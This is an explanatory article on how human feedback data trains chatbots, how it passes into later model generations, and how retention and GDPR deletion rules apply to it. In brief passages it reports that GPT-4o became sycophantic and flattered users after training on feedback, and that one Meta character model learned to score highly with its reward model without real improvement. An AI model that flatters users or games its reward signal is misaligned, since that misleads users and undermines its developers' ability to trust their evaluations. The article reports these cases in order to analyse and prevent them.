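# Keeping, Reusing and Deleting Human Feedback Data Across Model Generations

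## What human feedback data is and how it passes from one model to the next

Human feedback data consists of people's judgements of what a language model wrote, together with the conversations those judgements refer to. A judgement may be a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a choice between two answers, a score or a corrected text. Companies that build chatbots, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Meta (Meta AI), train on these judgements because a model that has only been trained on an enormous body of text can continue almost any document but often fails to do what a user asks. Nobody can write a complete formula for a good answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better, and a model can be trained on those judgements.

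Human judgements about a model tend to outlast it, so with each new model generation (a released model and the training run behind it) the developer has a store of judgements about earlier models. Some of these still hold. Others concern mistakes that newer models no longer make or reflect rules that the developer has since dropped, and some come from people who now want their data deleted. Which judgements a developer should keep, reuse or retire depends a good deal on where the feedback has already gone.

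### From a click to a preference pair

Suppose a user tells a chatbot which blood-pressure tablets they take and asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with them. The chatbot politely declines to answer and advises the user to see a doctor. The user wanted an answer, so they press thumbs-down.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is one bit of information, but it leads Anthropic to store the entire related conversation for up to five years, according to the company's *Is my data used for model training?*. Before using the feedback, Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID, such as an email address, and it does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. Anything the user typed in the rated conversation remains, including personal details. Under the policy in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a user who has opted out of training but then rates a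 response allows the whole conversation to be used for training. On the Playground, a page where programmers try out models, OpenAI lets organisations switch on a thumbs-down button that lets users share the conversation so far, including uploaded files.

The stored record therefore has two parts. The label, which is the judgement itself, contains nothing about anyone's health. The conversation does.

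A single thumbs-down is hard to use for training because it rates one response, with nothing to compare it to, and the user gives no reason. Clicks are also rare. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot received a heart reaction. They assembled a million examples, raised the share of hearts to 10%, and counted every response without a heart as a zero, although most zeros presumably mean only that the user didn't bother to react. The model they trained on this data sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since users seldom react to a refusal with a heart.

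OpenAI ran into a related bias in April 2025, when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra training signal for GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's early assessment that several changes together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift.

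Paid raters supply a different kind of label. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test labeled data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They followed written instructions and ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. These labels are more orderly than clicks, but they reflect the developer's instructions as much as the raters' own taste. Han and colleagues object that expert raters may not share the priorities of everyday users.

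Another team at Meta did the opposite, taking its main training signal from paid raters rather than users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tried five user signals, including thumbs-down, and found the data noisy even after heavy filtering. It kept only two, thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation, and used them only to help select training examples. In that system, the ibuprofen user's thumbs-down would have had no direct effect on the model.

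A rater might still have seen the conversation, because raters need material to judge and it comes from users. Nie and colleagues ran users' conversations through privacy and safety filters and showed a selection to raters, who ranked alternative replies or rewrote poor ones. For the ibuprofen question, a model would write a second reply, perhaps explaining the interaction and when to call a doctor, and a rater would mark it as better than the refusal. The developer would then have a preference pair, which is one prompt with two responses, one of them marked as better. Either the user, whose words form the prompt, or the rater, whose judgement forms the label, could ask for that record to be deleted.

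Developers train on only some of the preference pairs they collect. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta had raters grade each preference on four levels, from marginally to significantly better. Meta trained only on pairs in the top two levels and dropped the near-ties.

### From pairs to scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses the pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. The usual link between rewards and human choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For two responses a and b to the same prompt:

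P(a is preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here P is the probability that a rater picks a over b, r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, P is 50%. If a's reward is higher by 1, P is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, P is about 95%. Ouyang and colleagues note that the difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one response to the other.

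To train the reward model, the developer usually starts from a copy of a language model, replaces the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number, and adjusts the weights to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Each pair changes the weights in proportion to the probability that the reward model currently gives to the wrong order. That probability is about 0.05 for a pair that the model ranks correctly by a margin of 3, and about 0.95 for a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same margin. Old pairs that agree with the rest of the dataset therefore come to have little effect, while old pairs that contradict newer ones continue to affect the weights.

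This formula depends only on the differences between scores. If a reward model added 10 to the score of every response to the ibuprofen question, its predictions would be the same. A score of 4 from last year's reward model therefore may not mean the same thing as a 4 from this year's.

### From scores to a new model

The developer then trains the language model, which researchers call the policy. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Without a constraint, this process would push the policy towards any odd text that happens to score well. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore subtracted from the score a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting model. They did this partly to keep the policy coherent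 and partly to keep it to the kinds of response that the reward model can score meaningfully.

With this penalty, the best possible policy has a simple form:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

For a given prompt, y is a response, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model writes it, r(y) is its reward, and π*(y) is its probability under the best policy. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so to get π*(y), one multiplies the two factors for every possible response and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β is the strength of the penalty. The larger it is, the closer the best policy stays to the starting model and the less the reward affects it.

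If a starting model refuses the ibuprofen question 90% of the time and otherwise answers it, and a reward model scores the answer 1 higher than the refusal, the best policy with β = 1 answers 23% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds of an answer are multiplied by about 22,000, and the best policy almost never refuses. Real training only approaches this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues computed it for a test case in which they knew the true reward, and found that their policy was well short of it after two million practice texts, though longer training closed most of the gap. Even so, the formula explains why small errors in a reward model matter, since the policy responds to the exponential of the score.

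Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula for the best policy around. If a policy is the best one for some reward, then that reward must be

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The awkward last term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is an expression for the rater's choice that contains only the policy and its starting model:

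P(a is preferred to b) = σ(β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β log(π(b)/π₀(b)))

The developer can now adjust the policy π directly to make the labels more probable. Each step raises the probability of the winning response and lowers that of the losing one, and the step is larger when the policy ranks the two responses in the wrong order. The developer doesn't need to train or store a reward model, but can still calculate an implied reward from the finished policy.

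The training method affects how the text in a feedback record reaches the model. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* that the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF uses the prompts and discards the responses that came with them, so the responses that people judged influence the policy only through the reward model's scores. DPO trains the policy directly on the judged responses. Pappu and colleagues found that models trained with a close relative of DPO were more likely to reproduce preference data than models trained with RLHF.

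### Four ways into the next generation

By this point the thumbs-down has become a stored pair and has affected a reward model and a policy, if only slightly. The pair, the reward model, the policy and text that the policy writes can each pass its influence on to the developer's next model.

The simplest form of reuse is to train again on the same preference pairs. When Ziegler and colleagues gathered labels during training, they periodically retrained their reward model from scratch on all the labels collected so far. They note that this is always feasible because human data is expensive, so there will be little of it. Llama 3 went through six rounds of training after its initial stage. In each round, the reward model trained on all the preference data available, while DPO mostly used the latest batches. Nie and colleagues mixed preference data from Llama 3.1, a general-purpose assistant,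 into the training of their character chatbots to maintain performance on standard tests. Companies also reuse pairs from other companies. The reward models in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the previous family, trained on public datasets from Anthropic and OpenAI alongside more than a million of Meta's own comparisons, and the team saw no harm from the mixture.

A reward model can also remain useful after the pairs it was trained on are gone. Han and colleagues used the reward model they had trained on heart reactions to score the responses of ten versions of Meta's chatbot to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions in live tests. They recommend using the score as one of several checks before any release. Past feedback used this way affects which model the public gets, even if no new model is trained on it.

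Then there are the weights. Developers rarely begin each project from nothing. Han and colleagues started from a version of Llama 3 that had already learned to follow instructions, with all the labels behind it, and the *Llama 2* team built its reward models out of earlier chat models. The best-policy formula makes the consequence visible. If a first round of training with reward r₁ produces a policy, and a second round with reward r₂ and the same β starts from that policy, the result is proportional to

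π₀(y) × exp((r₁(y) + r₂(y))/β).

The old reward is still part of the sum. If the first round favoured refusing the ibuprofen question by a margin of 1, the second round must favour answering by 1 just to return to the original odds. Actual training is messier than this ideal case, but the direction of the effect seems clear enough.

The last kind is derived data, which consists of outputs, scores or synthetic examples that a developer produces with the help of earlier feedback. A common technique is rejection sampling. For each prompt, the Llama 3 team drew between 10 and 30 responses from its latest model, used its reward model to pick the best, and trained the next model to imitate it. *Llama 2* reports that the model's third version trained only on samples from the second and became worse at rhyming, so the team brought back the top samples from all earlier versions. The team also trained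 its smaller models on the selected outputs of the largest one.

Unwanted habits can pass from one model to the next in the same way. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the frequent goblin metaphors in its models' writing to a reward signal for a playful personality. It also reports many goblin examples in the training data of GPT-5.5, a later model that never launched with that personality. OpenAI does not say that the reward signal came from human labels, but the mechanism would be the same if it did.

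If the ibuprofen user now asks for deletion and the developer erases the stored conversation and its label, nobody can train on that pair again. The deletion doesn't change the reward model's scores or the weights of released models, and later models that start from those weights inherit them. Derived data complicates deletion further. Nie and colleagues ran rejection sampling on prompts from user traffic, so a user's own words can be in a second dataset, paired with a reply from a different model. A thorough developer would have to find that copy too, which is harder when the data has been de-linked from user IDs.

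### How a label ages

Labels lose value when the model whose outputs were labeled is replaced, or when the norm behind the labels changes. These two problems have different remedies.

In the first case, a newer model has replaced the one that wrote the responses, and the label has become off-policy data. Suppose a rater preferred a rambling answer about ibuprofen to a flat refusal. The judgement may still be sound, but if the current model produces neither, and the choice is now between two decent answers, the label is of little help. *Llama 2* describes collecting new comparisons before every round because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly once the policy starts to write differently.

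Nie and colleagues found that a reward model trained on labels up to September 2024 picked the rater's choice 72.5% of the time on pairs from its own period, but only 56% to 58% of the time on the batches from October, November and December. Guessing would score 50%. Those pairs came from stored conversations; on pairs from live chats with raters, accuracy fell from 61% to between 50% and 51%. The team had kept its instructions to raters nearly constant, so a change of rules explains little of this. The old and new labels did not conflict either. A reward model trained on everything up to December scored 74% on the September pairs, slightly better than the September model. The old labels were still correct, but they did not cover the later pairs.

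How much this matters depends on the task. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to write cheerful or vivid prose, labels on the original model's outputs worked as well as labels gathered during training. For summaries of news articles and forum posts, labels gathered during training gave better results.

The other kind of ageing makes a label outdated, meaning that the developer's current rules or raters would reverse it. If a developer once told raters to favour a referral to a doctor over any statement about medicines, and now tells them to favour a careful answer, then every pair in which the referral won now has the wrong label. *CharacterFlywheel* describes a milder case. The twelfth version of its model used so many emojis that conversations began to feel like templates, and for later versions the team changed both its instructions to raters and its mix of data. A reply that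 had won partly because of its emojis might well lose under the new instructions. Rules can even differ within one project. Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

The age of feedback data is a poor guide to whether it is off-policy or outdated. A label from last week is outdated if the rules changed yesterday, even if the current model wrote both responses. A five-year-old label on responses from a withdrawn model may still express a norm that nobody disputes. New comparisons on the new model's outputs fix the off-policy problem, and the old pairs can usually stay in the dataset. Keeping pairs with outdated labels is harmful because they contradict newer data and so have the most influence on training.

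A contested label is one that informed raters disagree about even when it is new, as two pharmacists might disagree about how much a chatbot should tell a stranger on blood-pressure tablets. Such disagreement is common. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and Ziegler and colleagues, choosing the best of four texts under instructions they had written themselves, agreed about 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula can't record this disagreement because it allows only one number per response. If raters split into two firm camps of equal size over a pair, the two responses get equal rewards, just as they would if no rater had a preference.

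Whether this does damage depends on how the data is used. Nie and colleagues asked three raters about each of a set of pairs. Reward models trained on one randomly chosen label per pair scored roughly 71% on the unanimous cases, about the same as models trained only on unanimous cases, compared with 67% without training. When the test used single random labels, the gain from training almost disappeared. They caution that the result concerns taste in conversation, and that factual work may need stricter agreement. You also can't tell from a file with one label per pair and no dates whether a label was contested when the rater gave it or has become outdated since.

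Developers and their critics hold four views about what to do with feedback data. Some would keep it and pool it across generations, some would delete it on request and on a schedule, some would retire old labels and replace them with labels based on written rules, and some would keep old labels with their dates and disagreements attached. They disagree about how much of a person's feedback remains in a trained model, whether the right to erasure applies to that model, whether anyone can remove the feedback's influence after training, how outdated and contested labels shape later models, and what stored feedback could reveal in a lawsuit, a breach or the sale of a company.

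## The view that feedback should be kept and pooled across generations

Developers that keep old feedback tend to explain why in only a sentence or two beside the policy. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced a five-year retention period and explains only that the longer period supports model development and safety improvements. Meta says that it adds to its AI training data on a rolling basis and that the data's labels may include human ratings.

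The first argument for keeping feedback is that it is expensive to collect. Suppose a rater needs three minutes to read a conversation and compare two replies. A million comparisons, roughly what Meta collected for Llama 2, would then take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. A developer could in principle pay for those comparisons again, but it could not collect the same users' clicks again, because those users were reacting to a particular answer on a particular day, often from a model the company has since withdrawn. Deleting a label is also irreversible, while a developer that keeps one can always leave it out of the next training run.

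Pooling old labels may also provide enough examples of rare subjects. If one prompt in 10,000 is about drug interactions, a batch of 50,000 pairs has about five of them, which is too few to teach a reward model much, but twenty batches have about a hundred. On this view, developers should correct a fault by adding labels to the pool rather than starting a new one. For example, the reward model for Nie and colleagues' character chatbots favoured English replies to users who wrote in Hindi. The team collected extra preference pairs to counter the bias and added examples of the failure to its other training data. On a hard test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%.

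Two other arguments for keeping old feedback are that it may explain why a later model misbehaves and that outsiders can use it to check a company's account of its training.

### What companies keep after a rating

An earlier Anthropic help page, *How long do you store personal data?*, gave the retention period for feedback as ten years. In 2025 the company set a five-year period for feedback and for ordinary chats that users allow it to train on, and left the period for other chats at 30 days. Anthropic announced this as an extension, which was true for the chats it could train on, but it seems to have shortened the period for feedback.

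According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google keeps feedback that human reviewers have seen, along with the related conversation, for up to three years and disconnects both from the user's account. Google says it keeps this material because people have to look at it to identify and report problems, which the law sometimes requires. OpenAI gives no retention period for feedback in its explanation of how it trains on users' data. Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025) gives no fixed period either, and Meta decides case by case how long it needs information.

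Deleting a chat may not delete the copy stored with a user's rating. Google keeps chats that reviewers have seen, and any feedback attached to them, for up to three years even if the user deletes their activity. In *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises to permanently delete chats within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or must keep them for security or legal reasons. In *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic promises to remove deleted chats from its storage within 30 days and not use them in future training, though they remain part of training runs already under way and of finished models. Anthropic lists feedback separately on that page, with a five-year term, and doesn't say whether deleting a chat also deletes the copy stored with a rating. Meta said that it would not use deleted chats for future training, according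 to Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024). Meta's instructions for deleting chats mention only that users will no longer see them in their history.

Opting out of training offers less protection than it appears to, because companies treat a rating as a separate permission. If a Gemini user turns off the Keep Activity setting, Google stores new chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them. If they then submit feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats as context, including uploaded files, and may use all of it to develop its models. If the person who asked about ibuprofen rated the answer, Google could keep that chat for three years instead of three days, along with whatever else they had asked in the previous 24 hours.

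Anthropic applies a similar rule to business customers. It does not train on their chats by default, but it may train on a conversation that an employee has rated, and it keeps that conversation for as long as it would keep a consumer's. The owner of a business account can switch off the rating buttons. When consumers withdraw permission for training, Anthropic also excludes their earlier chats from future training, while OpenAI's opt-out covers only new conversations.

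OpenAI's rule that a rating overrides an opt-out doesn't quite match its *Privacy designed with intelligence*, which lists feedback from paid trainers, employees, red teamers (people who try to provoke harmful answers) and users "whose data control settings allow model improvements". In 2024 Meta offered an opt-out only in Brazil and Europe, according to Axios.

### What a growing pool did for one reward model

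The best public evidence for pooling comes from Nie and colleagues, who trained four reward models between September and December 2024. They trained each model on all the labels available up to its date, then tested all four on every batch. The table shows the percentage of pairs from stored conversations on which each model picked the rater's choice.

| Labels up to | September pairs | October pairs | November pairs | December pairs | All pairs |
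|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 | 65.2 |
| 18 October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 | 67.2 |
| 18 November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 | 72.0 |
| 29 December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 | 74.6 |

On pairs from live chats between raters and the AI characters, accuracy on all the data rose from 57.3% to 65.0%. Nie and colleagues conclude that preference data accumulates well, which they attribute to keeping their instructions to raters nearly constant.

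Most of the rise from 65.2% to 74.6% came from new labels, so it is not strong evidence for keeping everything. Accuracy rose by less than two points on the September pairs. It rose by 16 to 20 points on pairs from the other three months, because the later reward models had trained on labels from those months and the first had not. New labels are clearly valuable, but a developer deciding what to delete needs to know whether the old labels still help once the new ones have arrived.

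The team does not report a reward model trained on the December batch alone, which would have largely answered that question. If such a model had also scored 74% on December pairs, the earlier labels would have added nothing to performance on current data.

In the table, accuracy on December pairs rose from 57.5% to 61.9% when the team added the October and November batches to the September one, before it had any December labels. Adding the December labels then raised accuracy by another 12.3 points. The first gain may have come from November being close to December rather than from the larger pool, since adding October alone lowered accuracy to 55.5%.

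If old labels help with new pairs, each reward model's accuracy on the newest batch it had trained on should rise as the pool grows. On stored conversations, accuracy was almost flat, at 72.5%, 72.1%, 72.5% and 74.2%. On live chats, it rose from 60.8% to 66.9%, with a dip in November. Some batches may have been easier than others, so neither series is strong evidence. Pooling seems to have been harmless here and may have been modestly useful.

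The setting was also about as favourable to pooling as a developer could hope for, because the batches span 14 weeks and all the labels concern one entertainment product under nearly constant rules. A five-year store would cover a period almost twenty times as long and probably include several rule changes.

Nie and colleagues compared old and new prompts by training two copies of the same model, one on prompts from the latest model's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. In a live test, the copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth (how much active users used the chatbot) and 1.6% more engagement breadth (how many users were active). The team also rebuilds its rejection-sampling data from the most recent traffic for every new model. In this system, users' conversations lost much of their value as training prompts within months, even though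 old labels remained accurate.

Developers can't avoid this by keeping the labels and deleting the text, because a record that someone preferred the first reply to the second can't be used for training without the text. But the text needn't come from users. In the live chats, raters held the conversations themselves, and accuracy on those pairs also rose as the pool grew.

A developer could also remove personal details from the conversations it keeps. A careful answer about ibuprofen is probably better than a flat refusal for most people on blood-pressure tablets, so a comparison of the two replies would still be useful without the user's name, age and dosage. But if the better reply depended on the user's mention of kidney disease, the label would make no sense without that detail.

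### Old records and later faults

The twelfth version of Meta's character model, which overused emojis, is a good test of what a developer needs to explain a fault. In its live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. For each version, Nie and colleagues had measured how often the reward model rated the new model's replies above the old one's. Successful versions usually scored between 50% and 65%, but version 12 scored 70.7% on prompts from users and only 43.7% on prompts from internal testing. The team concluded that the policy had become good at getting high ratings from the reward model on one kind of traffic without improving in general. It now treats anything above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%.

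Calculating those percentages required conversations at the time, but comparing version 12 with its predecessors required only the percentages, which contain nothing personal and which a company could keep forever. The gap between the two scores also shows the risk of relying entirely on internal chats, since a model can score very differently on users' prompts.

Other faults can't be explained without the text. Emojis became more common in replies during training because the policy was imitating the style of earlier turns in the conversations used as its prompts. The reward model had seemed the likely cause, so the team removed all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them and trained again. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. A table of win rates would not have revealed the actual cause. But these prompts came from the run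 under investigation, so the team would have needed to keep them only for the length of the project, not for years.

A partial record of a conversation is sometimes enough to find a problem in feedback data. Nie and colleagues noticed that users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model is thanking them or wishing them a good night, so a model trained on those clicks learns to flatter. A developer can find this pattern from the rated reply and its place in the conversation, without the user's messages.

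The best reason to keep old text for years is that people can't predict which statistics they will later want. Nie and colleagues keep a list of stylistic habits, such as the phrase "I feel like", and add to it as the model changes. They check whether each habit is more common in winning replies than in losing ones. Suppose a developer notices in 2028 that its chatbot calls every question fascinating, and wants to know whether raters rewarded this in 2026. The developer can only find out if it still has the replies from 2026. OpenAI investigated a similar question when it searched for the origin of its models' goblin metaphors.

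Even so, most of the habits on the team's list depend only on the reply. A developer could therefore keep the model's replies with their labels and delete what the users wrote. In the ibuprofen case, it would keep a polite refusal and a thumbs-down. Some private information could remain, because models often repeat what users tell them, and the refusal might name the tablets. But the replies and labels would reveal far less than the whole conversation, and they would be enough for most investigations of style. To investigate a complaint that a model gave dangerous advice, the developer would also need the user's question.

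### Records for an outside check

A company's claims about its training are more credible if someone else can check them. Suppose a journalist alleges that a chatbot plays down women's heart symptoms because raters once preferred reassuring replies. An auditor with the old preference pairs could compare the replies to women that raters preferred with the replies to men that they preferred. If the company had deleted the pairs and kept only a description of them, the auditor would have to rely on someone having made that comparison before the deletion.

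The EU's AI Act (2024) mostly requires companies to keep descriptions of their data rather than the data itself. Under Article 53 and Annex XI, the provider of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, must write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation covers the training method, the type and origin of the data, the number of data points, and how the provider selected and cleaned them. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there to keep a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for these models, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed and Meta did not. Signatories to its transparency chapter agree to keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years. Neither these documentation rules nor the code requires a company to keep the conversations or the labels.

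The Act is stricter about high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Article 18 requires their providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, including a description of how people labelled the data. Article 19 requires them to keep automatic logs of the system's operation for at least six months. Under Article 74, authorities can demand access to the training data, which gives providers a reason to keep it. But the Act sets no period for keeping that data, and EU privacy law limits how long a company may store personal data. A developer could delete a three-year-old thumbs-down on an ordinary chatbot without breaching any of these record-keeping duties, as long as its documentation still described the data correctly.

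An auditor wouldn't need the whole store in any case. To estimate what share of preference pairs has some flaw, one can draw n pairs at random and check them. The margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence, is at most

1.96 × √(0.25/n).

The margin of error for a random sample of 10,000 pairs is about one percentage point, whether the store holds a million pairs or a hundred million. A company could keep a random 10,000 pairs from each model generation, delete the rest, and still let an outsider check most general claims about its feedback. Preferably, someone outside the company would draw the sample.

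Small groups and rare faults are harder to measure from a sample. If 1% of the pairs concern medicines, a sample of 10,000 has about a hundred of them, and the margin of error for that group grows to roughly ten percentage points. A flaw that affects one pair in 10,000 might not turn up at all. Keeping more pairs on sensitive subjects would help, but users have the most reason to want those conversations deleted.

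## The view that feedback should be deleted on request and on a schedule

The user who asked about ibuprofen had an answer within seconds. If the developer keeps the conversation for another five years, the company and future users of its models benefit, while the person who asked bears the risk that a stranger will read about the blood-pressure tablets. People who favour deletion start from this imbalance. They can accept that old feedback is useful and still hold that a company should have to show why it needs to keep other people's words.

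The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law since 2018, puts this view into detailed rules. A company must delete personal data once it no longer needs it, even if nobody complains, and a person can often demand deletion sooner. These duties clearly cover stored conversations and labels. It is disputed whether they also cover a model trained on that data, and European regulators gave an opinion on this in 2024 (Opinion 28/2024).

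### Whose data a rated conversation contains

Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. What users type about their own health, a colleague or a relative clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether labels do, because a record that reply B beat reply A doesn't seem to be about anybody.

The closest ruling from the EU's highest court is *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2017). A trainee accountant who had failed an exam asked the Irish accountants' institute for all the data it held on him. The institute sent 17 documents but withheld his marked script, arguing that it contained no personal data. The Court ruled that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. Exam answers meet all three tests because they reveal what the candidate knows, are used to assess him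 and can affect his career. The examiner's comments also meet these tests, and the Court held that they are the personal data of both the candidate and the examiner.

A rater resembles the examiner, but the reply being marked comes from a model, which has no privacy rights, so nobody is quite in the candidate's position. The Court also contrasted exams with representative surveys, which seek information that is independent of the person answering. Feedback collection looks more like a survey, because Meta wants to know which reply people prefer and has little interest in what one rater's choice reveals about that rater.

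A later judgment, *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), removes much of this doubt. The Court held that an opinion is necessarily linked to the person who holds it, so a regulator need not also examine its purpose or effect. A thumbs-down expresses an opinion, so it is probably the personal data of the user or paid rater who gave it, as long as the developer can tell who that was.

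A contractor's label may also be the user's data, depending on what the contractor wrote. A bare preference for reply B reveals nothing about the user, but a corrected reply that warns against ibuprofen because of the user's kidney disease does. The same distinction probably applies to the model's own replies. A stock refusal that any user would get is probably not the user's data, just as the Court excluded the exam questions from the candidate's data, but a refusal that lists the user's medications probably is.

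*Nowak* also limits the right to have inaccurate data corrected. The trainee could not use it to fix his wrong answers, because the script served its purpose of recording what he knew on the day. An outdated label likewise accurately records what a rater preferred at the time, so the accuracy rule probably doesn't oblige a developer to reverse it when norms change. A misclick is different, because the Court counted an examiner's comments as inaccurate if they failed to record the examiner's real assessment.

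The Court added that a candidate may be able to have the script and comments destroyed once the result can no longer be challenged, because the institute then no longer needs to keep them in a form that identifies him. Deletion schedules for feedback are much harder to agree on because model development, unlike an exam, has no obvious end.

### How long a developer may keep feedback

Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR lets a company keep data in a form that identifies people for only as long as its purposes require. The article gives no number of years, so the limit depends on how the company describes its purpose. If the purpose is to improve its models, the company could keep the data indefinitely. Defenders of the rule answer that the GDPR requires specified purposes, and that a purpose is specific only if someone could tell when the company has achieved it. A company could meet that test by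 stating its purpose as training and testing the reward models for the next two releases, rather than as improvement in general.

On this view, a developer can decide partly by experiment how long to keep feedback. It could train one reward model on all its labels and another on all but the oldest year's, compare them on current pairs, and delete the oldest year's labels if the difference is negligible. Nie and colleagues found that users' recent prompts were more useful than older ones after only months, which suggests that such tests would sometimes favour short retention periods for conversations. Anthropic did not mention any such test when it announced its five-year retention period.

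Article 5 allows longer storage for scientific research, statistics and archiving in the public interest, provided there are safeguards. A developer might argue that training a commercial model is research. In 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, adopted draft guidelines to clarify the rules for research, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*.

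Deleting feedback on a schedule also protects people who will never request deletion. When someone describes a colleague's illness to a chatbot and rates the answer, the colleague doesn't know the record exists. Article 14 of the GDPR normally requires a company to inform people whose data it got from someone else, but it makes an exception where this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A developer that has a first name and no address could probably rely on that exception, which would leave automatic deletion as the only protection the colleague is likely to get.

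### When a person can demand deletion

Under Article 17, a person can demand erasure if the company no longer needs the data, if they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal basis for processing the data, if they successfully object to the processing, if the company processed the data unlawfully, if another law requires deletion, or if an online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

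A developer that relies on consent must let people withdraw it at any time, and under Article 7 withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. If one click on thumbs-down counts as consent to store and train on a conversation, then withdrawing should also take about one click, for instance on a delete button beside the rating, rather than an email to a privacy office. Withdrawal does not make the developer's earlier use of the data unlawful.

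A developer may instead rely on its legitimate interests, which requires no consent but exposes it to objections under Article 21. If a person objects for reasons connected with their own situation, the developer must stop processing their data unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override the person's interests. Few developers could show a compelling need for one conversation out of a million. Under the 1995 directive, which applied to the accountancy trainee, the person objecting had to show compelling grounds instead.

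Health data has stricter rules. Article 9 prohibits its use unless one of a list of exceptions applies, and the list includes explicit consent but not legitimate interests. It seems doubtful that someone who presses thumbs-down under a bad answer has explicitly agreed to have their medical details stored for years. If they haven't, and no other exception fits, the developer had no right to store the conversation, and the user can demand erasure on that ground. Consent is even harder to establish when the user mentions a sick colleague, because the colleague hasn't agreed to anything. Developers that filter out health conversations before storing feedback avoid most of this problem, but they also lose the examples they need for medical questions.

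A company may refuse to delete data to protect freedom of expression, to comply with a legal duty or carry out a public task, to serve public health, or to bring or defend legal claims. It may also refuse for research, archiving or statistics, but only as far as deletion would make that work impossible or seriously impair it. Removing one preference pair barely changes a reward model, so a developer could hardly use this exception to refuse a single user's request. It might have a better case if thousands of people with the same rare condition requested deletion at once.

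The developer has one month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex. Under Article 19 it must also tell everyone it gave the data to about the deletion, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It can easily notify a firm that employs raters on its behalf, but the publisher of a public dataset, such as the Anthropic and OpenAI comparisons that Meta used for Llama 2, can't contact everyone who has downloaded it.

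### Why de-linking protects users and obstructs their requests

Anthropic and Google both disconnect feedback from the account that gave it. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de-identification*, describes the purpose of such measures as legal rather than technical, because identifiable data is regulated. But they also have practical benefits. An employee who reads the ibuprofen conversation can't see whose it is, and neither can a thief who steals only that database. The drawback is that if the user asks for deletion, the developer has no way to find the record.

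The 2025 judgment concerned data that was handled much like feedback. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited the former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on a decision about compensation. It received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people and gave each comment a random code. The staff who read the comments had no access to the key that connected codes to names. The agency then sent 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte, without the key, and some commenters complained that nobody had told them.

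The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the comments remained personal data for the agency because it still had the key, even though the staff reading them did not. The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte, provided that it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters by other means, such as cross-checking. According to the press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the duty to inform people about who will receive their data depends on the position of the organisation that collects it, so the agency could not avoid that duty by coding the comments later. The case concerned the privacy rules for EU institutions, but the Court interprets their definition of personal data in the same way as the GDPR's.

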